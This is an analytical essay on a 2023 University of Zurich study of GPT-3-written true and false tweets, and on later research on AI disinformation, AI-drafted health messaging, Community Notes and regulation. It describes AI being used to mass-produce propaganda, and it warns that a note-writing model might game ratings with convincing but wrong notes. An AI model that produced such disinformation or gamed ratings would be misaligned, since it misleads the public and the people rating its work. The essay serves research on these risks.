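# What Giovanni Spitale and his co-authors concluded about AI, disinformation and public information

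## The 2023 study and its authors' warning about disinformation at scale

In June 2023 three researchers at the University of Zurich published an experiment in which people read tweets and judged whether each one was true and whether a person or a machine had written it. The machine was GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions) that the American company OpenAI had released in 2020. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) reported that when GPT-3 had written the tweets, readers recognised accurate ones more often and false ones slightly less often. Based on these results, they warned about disinformation in large quantities and made proposals for health authorities, AI developers and governments.

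Giovanni Spitale and Federico Germani led the work as postdoctoral researchers at the university's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, which Nikola Biller-Andorno directs. Spitale trained in philosophy and wrote his doctorate on the ethical dilemmas of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the University of Zurich's staff page *Giovanni Spitale*. The pandemic also shaped the paper, which set GPT-3 in the context of an "infodemic", the rapid spread of both true and false information, usually during a health crisis. Spitale and his co-authors used "disinformation" broadly, for any false, partly false or misleading content, whether or not the writer meant to deceive.

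### The experiment

The team chose 11 topics on which false claims circulate widely, including climate change, vaccine safety, masks, evolution, the flat Earth, 5G and homeopathic treatment for cancer. For each topic, they asked GPT-3 for ten accurate and ten false tweets, and they searched Twitter for real tweets of both kinds. They called GPT-3's tweets "synthetic" and the real ones "organic", assuming that people had written the real ones. Spitale and Germani then independently rated the tweets for accuracy and kept only those on which they agreed. A tweet with several claims counted as false if any of them was wrong.

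This left 220 tweets, 20 per topic, split evenly between true and false and between organic and synthetic. A script turned each into an image of a tweet with a random name, so that readers could judge it only by its text.

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT made this kind of software familiar. Of the 869 people who responded, 157 did not finish and 15 answered too fast to have read the tweets, which left 697. Most lived in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the United States or Ireland, and most held a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw one tweet per topic and was promised a score at the end.

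The results appear below as recognition scores, the share of correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of tweet | Accuracy judged correctly | Author judged correctly | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, true | 0.72 | 0.67 | 29.1 seconds |
| Synthetic, true | 0.84 | 0.34 | 21.0 seconds |
| Organic, false | 0.92 | 0.60 | 23.3 seconds |
| Synthetic, false | 0.89 | 0.40 | 19.9 seconds |

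Readers were therefore more likely to call a tweet accurate when GPT-3 had written it, whether the tweet was true or false. They judged 84% of GPT-3's true tweets accurate, compared with 72% of true tweets written by people. For false tweets, the figures were 11% and 8%. The difference was four times as large for true tweets as for false ones, and overall, readers classified GPT-3's tweets correctly more often than people's (87% compared with 82%). Spitale and colleagues called the effect for false tweets small.

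Readers' average score for identifying authorship was 0.50, which is what guessing would produce. They judged 63% of both the organic and the synthetic tweets to be written by a person. Germani later told the psychology news site PsyPost that participants took AI text for human more often than they did text by actual people (Dolan, 2023, *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media*). But the published averages are nearly equal, at 66% against 67% for true tweets and 60% each for false ones.

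### The argument from scale

Spitale and his co-authors were concerned about the three-point gap in the quiz, which would worry few people by itself, because of how text is made and spread online.

Language models generate text quickly and at almost no cost. Spitale told a reporter that he and Germani wanted to know whether GPT-3 could produce the falsehoods already found online "just much faster, at higher rates, and with less cost involved". In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of using Google's Gemini model with that of a Chinese content service that charges about $15 for a short article. Ten articles a day from the service would cost about $4,500 a month, while the same volume from Gemini would cost 30 cents. For comparison, Russia's Internet Research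 Agency employed about 400 people to publish nearly 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 US election.

Publishing can be automated too. Twitter offered a simple interface that let programs, or bots, post and reply without human supervision. Spitale and colleagues cited research finding that bots made up about 5% of Twitter's users and accounted for 20 to 29% of its content. They thought the same would hold for any platform that lets programs post.

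Readers cannot tell whether a machine wrote a text, so they cannot discount it for that reason. Later evidence supports this part of the argument. Williams and colleagues showed 2,340 people in Britain a mixture of human and machine-written election disinformation. Text from nine of the 13 models tested passed as human more than half the time, and text from the two best, Llama 3 and Gemini, passed more often than the human writers' text did.

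The authors wrote that with a large number of messages, "even small differences in effectiveness can have a substantial impact on public health". They expected the difference to grow with GPT-4 and its successors.

Spitale described the danger more vividly in interviews, telling MIT Technology Review that the prospect gave him nightmares. He told The Verge that such tools "could easily be weaponized to generate storms of disinformation on any topic", as Calma reported in *AI-generated tweets might be more convincing than real people, research finds*. In the same interview he called the technology neither good nor evil, "just an amplifier of human intentionality", close to the paper's wording. The University of Zurich's announcement, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*, extended the warning from public health to democracy. It described large-scale AI campaigns as a threat to the information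 ecosystem, meaning the people, institutions and platforms through which a society produces and judges information, and called for regulation.

Germani was more careful when he spoke to PsyPost a few weeks later. He said the study took place in a controlled setting and "we have yet to fully understand the real-world implications". He wanted larger studies on the platforms themselves to observe how people deal with AI-generated information and whether it changes what they do about their health. This qualification matters because the argument about scale concerns what happens outside the survey.

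### From 8% to 11%

News reports gave very different impressions of the same gap. MIT Technology Review wrote that people were 3% less likely to spot false tweets written by AI. Fast Company Middle East, in *People believe GPT-3-created disinformation more readily than human-generated disinformation*, reported that belief in the AI's falsehoods was "37.5% higher". Both figures are arithmetically correct, since correct answers fell from 92% to 89%, a drop of three points, and wrong answers rose from 8% to 11%, a relative increase of 37.5%.

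The larger figure is imprecise because the published scores have only two decimals, and the unrounded values could put the increase anywhere between about 24% and 53%. Fast Company Middle East also wrote that 11% of participants believed the AI's disinformation, but the score counts judgements rather than participants, and a typical participant saw only two or three false tweets by GPT-3.

To see what the gap amounts to at scale, suppose people read false tweets a million times and err at the rates from the experiment.

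| Readings of false tweets | Author | Readings misjudged as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | People | 80,000 |
| 1 million | GPT-3 | 110,000 |
| 2 million | People | 160,000 |
| 2 million | GPT-3 | 220,000 |

Replacing human writers with GPT-3 adds 30,000 errors, while doubling the number of times the human tweets are read adds 80,000, even though the tweets are no more persuasive. A propagandist who kept human writers could match GPT-3's advantage by reaching 37.5% more readers. So the claim the study became known for, that AI lies more convincingly than people, is the weaker half of the warning. Most of the danger would have to come from volume, which the experiment did not measure.

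The example also assumes that the laboratory rates hold on a real platform. More importantly, it counts how many times tweets are read, and a program that can write a million tweets overnight can't ensure that anyone reads them.

### What the experiment left out

The participants judged each tweet without seeing the account's history, profile picture or followers. Spitale and colleagues list this as a limitation, since such details might help people notice a dubious source. But people taking a quiz about disinformation are also on their guard, while someone scrolling through a feed may not ask whether a post is true at all, so error rates outside the study could be higher or lower than 11%.

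The researchers also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A person who already thinks that vaccines cause autism will call a tweet saying so accurate without having been persuaded by it. They did not measure willingness to share the tweets or any later behaviour.

The study also compared GPT-3 with ordinary people, because the organic tweets came from a random sample of users, whereas a state that runs an influence campaign employs professionals. Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI-written falsehoods have any advantage. In their literature review, Williams and colleagues cite one in which readers found AI-generated news at least as credible as human-written news, and another in which readers rated AI-generated fake news as less accurate than fake news written by humans.

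### The sceptics' reply

The best-known objection to such warnings appeared a few months after the Zurich paper. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) did not dispute that AI makes falsehoods easy to produce. They argued that this was already easy, and that supply had never limited their spread. Anyone who wants conspiracy theories can find more of them online than they could ever read. Yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most of it. Attention is also finite, so the hard part of a campaign is getting people to look, and a language model does not make that easier.

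In terms of the worked example, they doubt that twice as many tweets would bring anything like twice as many readings.

They also argued that people read so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. In the Zurich study, GPT-3 helped true tweets more than false ones, by 12 points compared with three. This is reassuring only if honest communicators use the tool and readers see their posts.

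Simon and colleagues conceded that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong media. Averages can also hide important effects. The political scientist Michael Tomz, who worked on a separate experiment with GPT-3 propaganda, said in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* that narrow margins often decide elections, so a small effect can be enough to change the result. Propaganda also works better with repetition, which AI can provide at almost no cost.

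### Evidence from a working propaganda site

The closest thing to a field test of the scale argument is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, largely the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with a slant they chose. Researchers could date the switch because fragments of the instructions to the model appeared in the published text.

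In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site posted 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then gave 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten older and ten AI-assisted ones. Both sets increased readers' agreement with their claims. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

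Here the model brought volume and variety without any gain in persuasiveness, much as the arithmetic above would suggest. The evidence is limited, because other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time, and the study counted the articles published, not the people who read them. The operators used the site to launder more than a dozen invented stories. One of these, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and to members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the constant flow of other articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. If so, mass-produced text can be useful to a propagandist even when hardly anyone reads it, a possibility that the argument about finite attention does not cover.

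### Many voices saying the same thing

Volume might also make disinformation more effective through repetition. Campaigns have long posted one message from many accounts, a tactic known as "CopyPasta", but the identical wording reveals the coordination. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT paraphrase messages from two real campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about COVID-19. They called the result "AIPasta" and showed 1,200 people either the paraphrases, the identical copies or unrelated posts.

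Neither version significantly raised belief in the false claims across the whole sample. Compared with the group that saw unrelated posts, people who saw the paraphrases thought more of the public agreed with the campaign's story. The copies had no significant effect on this perception, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain whether paraphrasing works better. In an exploratory analysis, the paraphrases raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats. The AI-text detectors the researchers tried failed to flag the paraphrases.

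This gives some support to the Zurich authors' point that readers cannot tell where a text came from. Many differently worded posts can pass for the work of many people. Reading them seems to most readily change people's impression of what others think, at least after one sitting.

### From tweets to conversations

All of these studies concern text that people read without replying, but the largest effects in recent research come from conversations with AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.9 points further on a 100-point scale than a 200-word message by the same model, making it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the advantage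 was 3.6 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which fits the sceptics' doubts about personalised propaganda.

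A 2026 paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger competition than the random Twitter users of 2022. It compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. It also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. The idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them is less speculative now than in 2023, when Simon and colleagues set it aside as "entirely speculative at the moment".

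Spitale's worry that newer models would be more convincing looks well founded for conversation. But a conversation takes much more effort than reading a tweet. The British participants were paid volunteers who talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and a stranger online would have to be willing to talk for that long.

### Effects in the world

Large effects on whole societies have been harder to find. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that AI did not disrupt the 2024 elections as many commentators had expected, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that there had been no catastrophe, but warned against mistaking this for stability.

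More recently, in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 cases that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. People in Britain had seen this material tens of millions of times. Unlike the tweets in the Zurich study, much of it was video, such as fabricated clips of politicians announcing policies that did not exist. The sample includes only items that fact-checkers thought worth investigating, and they established beyond doubt that AI was involved in only 33 cases.

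The researchers judged each case's potential to cause specific harm, rather than measuring actual damage. They found substantive potential in 46 cases (41%), including online fraud, false health claims and incitement to unrest. The other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim.

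## The proposal that AI write public information and people check it

If GPT-3 makes true statements easier to recognise, health authorities could use it too, not only propagandists. Spitale and colleagues proposed a way to do this and drew it as a diagram with two phases. In the "initiation phase", people instruct GPT-3 to draft an information campaign. In the "evaluation phase", trained people check the drafts for accuracy.

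Next to their proposal, they drew the reverse arrangement, in which people write the campaign and AI assesses what is true. They called this "the current approach and consensus" and considered it inefficient. By "efficient" they meant that readers take in information quickly and in the way its writer intended. They thought this mattered most in a health crisis, when an authority has to reach large parts of the public quickly and clearly.

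### The evidence for AI as the writer

The case for letting AI write public information is based on GPT-3's 12-point advantage over people with true tweets and on how quickly readers judged them. Readers took an average of 21.02 seconds to judge a true tweet by GPT-3 and 29.14 seconds to judge one by a person, although the tweets were about the same length. GPT-3's advantage with false tweets was only a quarter as large, so an honest communicator would gain more from using it than a propagandist would.

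Spitale and colleagues inferred that GPT-3's text may be easier to read and understand than tweets by random Twitter users. But those users have no particular reason to write clearly for strangers, whereas a health agency employs people to do that. The researchers acknowledged the problem and wrote that a comparison with tweets by public health institutions could confirm or falsify their model.

GPT-3 produced an accurate tweet in 99 of 101 attempts, and Spitale and Germani removed the failures before choosing which tweets to show readers. The result is therefore weak evidence about GPT-3's raw output, but it fits the proposal because readers saw AI drafts that two experts had already checked.

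### AI-written messages against official ones

At about the same time, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, had GPT-3 write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination and compared a selection of them with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Participants rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and their arguments as stronger. The GPT-3 messages were again curated. Its output varied widely in quality, and people had to correct factual errors in it, which is a good reason to keep the checking phase.

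A more recent trial, reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (Leung, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used pictures as well as text. The researchers showed 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 a mixture of 25 AI-made advertisements and 25 from official bodies such as the World Health Organization, with the logos removed. The AI-made advertisements did at least as well on all five measures of perceived effectiveness and significantly better on four, but the differences were tiny, between 0.09 and 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

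Leung and colleagues also give an example of a delay that AI might shorten. Australian researchers and health advocates began warning about vaping among young people in early 2018, but the first mass media campaign came in 2021. Leung's team still needed time and a good deal of human work to make its own advertisements with AI. They started with 100 AI-made versions, took them to two focus groups, changed their method, combined words and images by hand, and interviewed nine more young people before settling on the final set.

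Official material did better in a trial that measured more than first impressions. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of several cancers, or the parents were unsure whether they had. Some parents read government leaflets and others talked to one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, in both cases for at least three minutes. Both versions were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

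Compared with parents who received no message, all three groups became more willing to vaccinate. The leaflets had the largest immediate effect, at 0.53 standard deviations, followed by the standard chatbot at 0.48 and a chatbot that gave shorter, more conversational replies at 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a measurable effect, and no group reported more vaccinations.

This seems to conflict with the political experiments described earlier, in which conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. But in those experiments the same AI model produced both, while in this trial the written message came from professionals who had presumably had time to get it right. The trial is also an imperfect test of the Zurich proposal, because a live chatbot replies before anyone can check its answers.

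Broader evidence suggests that AI is about as persuasive as people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* (2025), Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on intentions. *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025), a small study of 60 people, found that GPT-4 did better than human writers on some topics, such as side effects and stigma, and worse on others.

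An authority that discloses its use of AI may also lose some of the benefit. Participants in Karinshak and colleagues' research liked the AI messages less when the messages were labelled as AI-written. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar result from Ji and Zhang, who found that an AI label made corrections of health falsehoods less persuasive. But Leung and colleagues found no significant effect when they labelled advertisements as made with AI, so the effect of a label may depend on the audience or the format.

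Spitale and his co-authors predicted in 2023 that campaigns written by people would be less effective than those drafted by AI. That looks doubtful when the people are professional writers. A weaker version of the proposal is still reasonable, because an agency that can get equally good drafts sooner from AI has reason to use them even if they don't persuade more people.

### The evidence for people as checkers

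Spitale and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to judge whether tweets were true. It scored 0.89 on false tweets, about the same as the participants' 0.90. On true tweets it scored 0.64, compared with 0.78 for the participants, so it rejected more than a third of the true tweets.

These scores affect a campaign differently. Suppose an agency has 1,000 AI drafts, 20 of which contain something false, which is roughly the failure rate in the experiment. If checkers perform at the average rates above, the results are as follows.

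| Checker | False drafts approved (of 20) | Accurate drafts rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 2 | 216 |
| GPT-3 | 2 | 353 |

GPT-3 would reject more accurate drafts than people would. But a health agency most needs to avoid publishing false information, and GPT-3 and people are almost equally good at catching it. The experiment gave little reason to prefer people for that task.

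The proposal relies on people to catch mistakes in AI text, but those mistakes are harder to catch if readers believe AI text more readily whether or not it is true.

Spitale and his co-authors proposed training the people who check the information. Participants in their study had no special preparation, and the researchers wrote that "trained humans may perform much better than machines at performing this task". This is plausible, but they did not test it.

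They also cautioned that they had scored GPT-3's answers tweet by tweet but averaged each person's answers over several tweets. A discrepancy in the paper may matter more. According to the main text, GPT-3 judged the same tweets as the participants, but according to a figure caption, the comparison used only tweets written by people. The human scores match the averages for all the tweets. If GPT-3 judged only the human-written ones, the fair comparison on true tweets would be 0.72 for the participants against 0.64 for GPT-3, a gap of eight points instead of 14.

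### When the model knows who wrote the text

In 2025, two of the three authors, Germani and Spitale, again studied AI as a judge of text. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, they had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, including vaccination, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese company DeepSeek's Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. The researchers named a source, often a false one, in nine conditions and gave no information about the source in the other. *Science Advances* published the work in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

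When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models. Agreement fell for all four models when the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek's model had the largest overall drop, 6.18%, and its agreement on international politics fell by about 24%. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position.

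Germani and Spitale measured agreement, not factual accuracy. Many of the statements were policy opinions with no correct answer, and four models trained on similar text could agree and all be wrong. The high agreement is therefore no evidence that the models are good fact-checkers. The drop in agreement is more informative, because a reliable checker should not change its verdict on the same words when the author's nationality changes.

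A platform that moderates posts from around the world would have to worry about this bias, but a health agency that checks its own drafts can leave out who wrote them. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends running the same question with and without the source, or asking a second model. In the same announcement, Spitale said that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The university also advised people to treat the model as "drafting help" and add a human review, which is close to the 2023 proposal that AI write public information and people check it. But Germani and Spitale point out that people's judgements also depend on who is speaking, and they did not test whether human reviewers would be less biased.

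### AI writers and human raters on X

X, formerly Twitter, has since adopted a similar division of labour. Under its Community Notes scheme, volunteers write short, sourced corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to write notes too, but people still rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, on the grounds that trust in a note comes from those who evaluate it rather than from its writer.

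The parallel is close but inexact, because an AI writing a note has to decide whether a post is misleading and find evidence against it. This is part of the evaluation that the Zurich proposal reserved for people.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these programs, using a Grok model to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the notes. Over three months it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. The advantage was about ten percentage points among raters in the political centre, and it was clear on health and medicine.

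Raters who disliked a note could say why. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%, not a significant difference), but they were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because it corrected a joke. The AI notes were also longer and harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level compared with a seventh-grade level for human notes. GPT-3's supposed advantage in clarity evidently does not extend to every model and task.

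AI notes also did better across the whole platform. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. In Li and Bakker's sample, X displayed a smaller share of AI notes (13%) than of human ones (18%), probably because their program could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and late notes attract fewer ratings. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of all the notes shown to the public, according to the news site Indicator.

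All these results concern the notes' helpfulness, not their accuracy. An earlier study found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. Li, De and colleagues warned that a model trained to earn good ratings might learn to write notes that are convincing and wrong. The Zurich study also found that AI can write persuasive falsehoods, but here the rating system itself would reward them.

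X's own AI note-writing program learns from volunteers' ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run it, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026 while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It saves volunteers time by having other AI models reject weak drafts first. The program submitted notes for only 12 to 30% of the posts for which it had drafted them, depending on how strongly users had signalled that a post needed a note. People still make the final decision, but AI now does much of the checking as well as the writing.

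X has also tried closer cooperation, with less success. In "Collaborative Notes", which began in February 2026, AI drafts a note, and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the suggestions improved the drafts. But only 1.8% of these notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of those by people alone.

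One reason seems to be a shortage of raters. The typical collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one, and most people who rated a first draft didn't return to rate the second. A health agency could pay checkers instead of relying on volunteers, but if a trained person has to approve every message, the agency can publish no faster than its checkers can read.

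## Proposals on training data, access and regulation

Spitale and his co-authors also wanted to make disinformation harder to produce. Their proposals grew out of the finding that GPT-3 sometimes failed to produce false tweets on request. While they were collecting tweets, it almost always produced an accurate one when asked, but it produced a false one in only 80 of 102 attempts. They called these failures "disobedience", in quotation marks because GPT-3 has no intentions.

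### What GPT-3 did not write

In a draft of the paper from January 2023, Spitale and colleagues broke the figures down by topic.

| Topic | False tweets produced / requested |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 10 / 10 |
| Vaccine safety | 10 / 10 |
| Theory of evolution | 10 / 10 |
| 5G and COVID-19 | 10 / 10 |
| Antibiotics and viral infections | 8 / 9 |
| Mask safety | 8 / 10 |
| COVID-19 and influenza | 3 / 4 |
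| COVID-19 | 7 / 10 |
| Flat Earth | 6 / 10 |
| Homeopathy for cancer | 5 / 9 |
| Vaccines and autism | 3 / 10 |

A language model reproduces patterns from its training data, the text it learns from. If that text contains many rebuttals of a claim, the model may write a rebuttal even when someone asks it for the claim. Spitale and colleagues therefore inferred that GPT-3's training data might contain more debunking of the supposed link between vaccines and autism than of the other falsehoods. A year later, Germani, Spitale and Biller-Andorno called this explanation likely in *The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination* (2024).

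Spitale and his co-authors had not inspected the training data and knew only its main sources, which were a huge collection of web pages called Common Crawl, another web collection, two sets of books and Wikipedia. The results by topic also don't fit the explanation well. People have written a great deal to rebut false claims about climate change and evolution, yet GPT-3 produced every false tweet requested on both. It did the same for vaccine safety, although texts that debunk the link between vaccines and autism are also about vaccine safety. One possible answer is that the autism link is a single claim that many sources deny in nearly the same words, while there are countless false claims to make about vaccine safety.

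The numbers are also small, so three successes in ten attempts are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The difference between three and ten successes out of ten is probably not due to chance, but the order of the topics in the middle of the table could easily be.

Another explanation is fine-tuning, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from the original text. The paper identifies the model only as "GPT-3", a name that covers several versions. By early October 2022, when the team began its pilot survey, OpenAI was offering versions trained further on answers that people had written or rated highly. If those people preferred answers that corrected the myth about autism, the model would have learned to correct it, whatever the original data contained. Researchers could separate the two explanations by sending the same requests to a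 model before and after fine-tuning, or by searching the training data of a model whose developer has published that data.

Whether the refusals came from the training data or from fine-tuning matters because Spitale and his co-authors based a policy proposal on their inference. If fine-tuning caused the refusals, a developer could produce more of them without changing the original training data. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 complied with requests for disinformation more often than older OpenAI models, so newer models have not necessarily been more reluctant.

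### Verified data and named sources

In the 2023 paper, Spitale and colleagues proposed that developers verify the information in training data and let independent researchers examine where it came from. They also proposed that models trained this way report the sources behind their answers so that readers could check them. They admitted that checking might still be difficult because many sources probably contribute to any answer, but thought that declaring them "would be a good start".

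The amount of training text makes it very hard to verify. OLMo, a fairly small model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1.8 trillion words, according to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026). Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 60,000 years just to read them once. Software would have to do most of the checking, and GPT-3 was poor at recognizing true tweets as true. Newer models may be better at this, but even a low error rate would mean misjudging a vast amount of text.

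Developers could choose reliable sources instead of checking individual claims. This would probably reduce a model's mistakes when someone asks it an honest question. It would do less to prevent deliberate disinformation, because a model trained only on accurate statements about vaccines can still write the opposite when told to.

Naming sources has proved harder than it sounded in 2023. A model generates text from patterns and keeps no record of which document a claim came from. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (October 2026), Germani and Spitale warned that a model may invent citations, misinterpret them or attach them to claims they do not support. Systems that search for documents first and then write from them make the evidence easier to inspect. Germani and Spitale still tell users to check the original sources, and they note that people who know little about AI or searching for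 information may not notice a wrong citation.

In the 2023 paper, Spitale and his co-authors also raised the possibility of limiting access to the technology. Until disinformation could be identified efficiently, governments or developers might have to license the technology only to "trusted users", such as research institutions, or restrict it to certain applications. The authors did not explain who would decide which users to trust. Licensing only research institutions would also exclude the health agencies that were supposed to write their campaigns with AI, so the trusted users would have to include more than research institutions.

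### Controls on what models produce

By 2024, the emphasis had moved from verifying training data to publishing it. Germani and colleagues urged companies to release their datasets "regardless of their size and complexity". Outside researchers could then look for falsehoods and missing perspectives, developers could correct the biases this revealed, and the public would have more reason to trust the models. Publishing data is more practical than verifying it, since a company can do so without first establishing that all of it is true.

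They then went through a series of controls on the models' output and found problems with most of them.

Spitale and his co-authors started with content moderation, in which the developer tries to stop a model from producing harmful text. They considered it essential but described it as an arms race, because people keep finding ways to defeat each new safeguard.

Identity checks would require users to provide a phone number, an identity document or a verified social media account before using some AI services. The main aim was to stop bots from producing disinformation in bulk. But Germani and colleagues also wanted to guarantee users' anonymity, and said the checks should deter people without making them legally responsible for what they generate. It is hard to see how checks without legal consequences would do much to deter a determined propagandist.

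Developers could also build AI fact-checkers into their products to flag or correct false statements as the model produces them. The accuracy of these tools is in doubt, and Spitale and his co-authors cited an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which AI fact-checks did not help people tell accurate headlines from false ones, and sometimes reduced belief in accurate news. A warning may help someone who is about to share a falsehood by mistake, but it makes no difference to someone who asked for the falsehood, which is the case that most concerned Spitale and his co-authors in 2023. They also noted that fact-checkers can have interests and biases, and that powerful people can abuse the definition of disinformation.

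Spitale and his co-authors also suggested letting users report harmful content, and gave X's Community Notes as an example of a similar scheme. Reporting does not depend on the person who requested the text, because readers can do it. But readers have to recognise that the text is false, and if they cannot tell that AI wrote it, they will not know which developer to inform.

The remaining proposals were for developers and governments. Companies could publish how they tried to misuse their own systems and how they fixed the weaknesses. Governments could hold developers liable for what their systems produce, for example when a company demonstrably knew about the flaws at release. Finally, society could try to put as much effort into ethics and policy as it puts into building models. Germani and colleagues thought it could do this by speeding up policy work, slowing or even halting the development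 of more capable models, or both. On slowing or halting development, they cited the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments.

The most serious objection Spitale and his co-authors raised applies to nearly all of these proposals. Measures on datasets and output work only if the companies that provide the models cooperate, and they become "useless when malicious actors develop and host their own models". The co-authors therefore placed more hope in public literacy, which works no matter who runs the model.

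Some of the proposals are still useful against less determined people. Many who spread falsehoods have neither the skill nor the patience to run a model themselves, so they lose their easiest option when a commercial service refuses their requests. But the warning about disinformation at scale mostly concerned organised campaigns, whose operators have the strongest reasons to get around such limits.

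In their 2026 paper, Germani and Spitale held developers responsible for how they build and train models, institutions for how they deploy them, users for what they ask, and societies for the surrounding laws and norms. They insisted that sharing responsibility does not lessen it, but did not say how a court or regulator should divide the blame when several of these groups contribute to the same harm.

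### How urgently to regulate

The authors' published statements differ on whether regulation should wait for evidence of harm.

In the January 2023 draft, Spitale and colleagues wrote that action to regulate training datasets was "crucial", without conditions. They were more cautious in the version that *Science Advances* published in June. They wanted researchers to monitor how ChatGPT was changing the information landscape, and wrote that regulating training datasets would be crucial if the technology turned out to contribute to disinformation and worsen public health problems.

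The University of Zurich's announcement on the same day left out the condition. It said the researchers were calling for "stringent, evidence-based and ethically informed regulations", and Biller-Andorno said the findings underscored "the critical importance of proactive regulation". Spitale went further in his interview with Fast Company Middle East. He said that regulation was not moving fast enough and that "we are reaching a point of no return", because the technology was developing too quickly. He also worried about an arms race between companies to build more convincing models.

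The experiment supports the journal's wording better than the announcement's. It measured whether people in a quiz judged tweets correctly, and provided no evidence that AI had damaged anyone's health or that any particular law would help. The case for regulating training data still meets only half of the paper's own standard. AI clearly contributes to disinformation now, as the Russian propaganda site and the British fact-checking cases described earlier show, but neither study measured an effect on public health.

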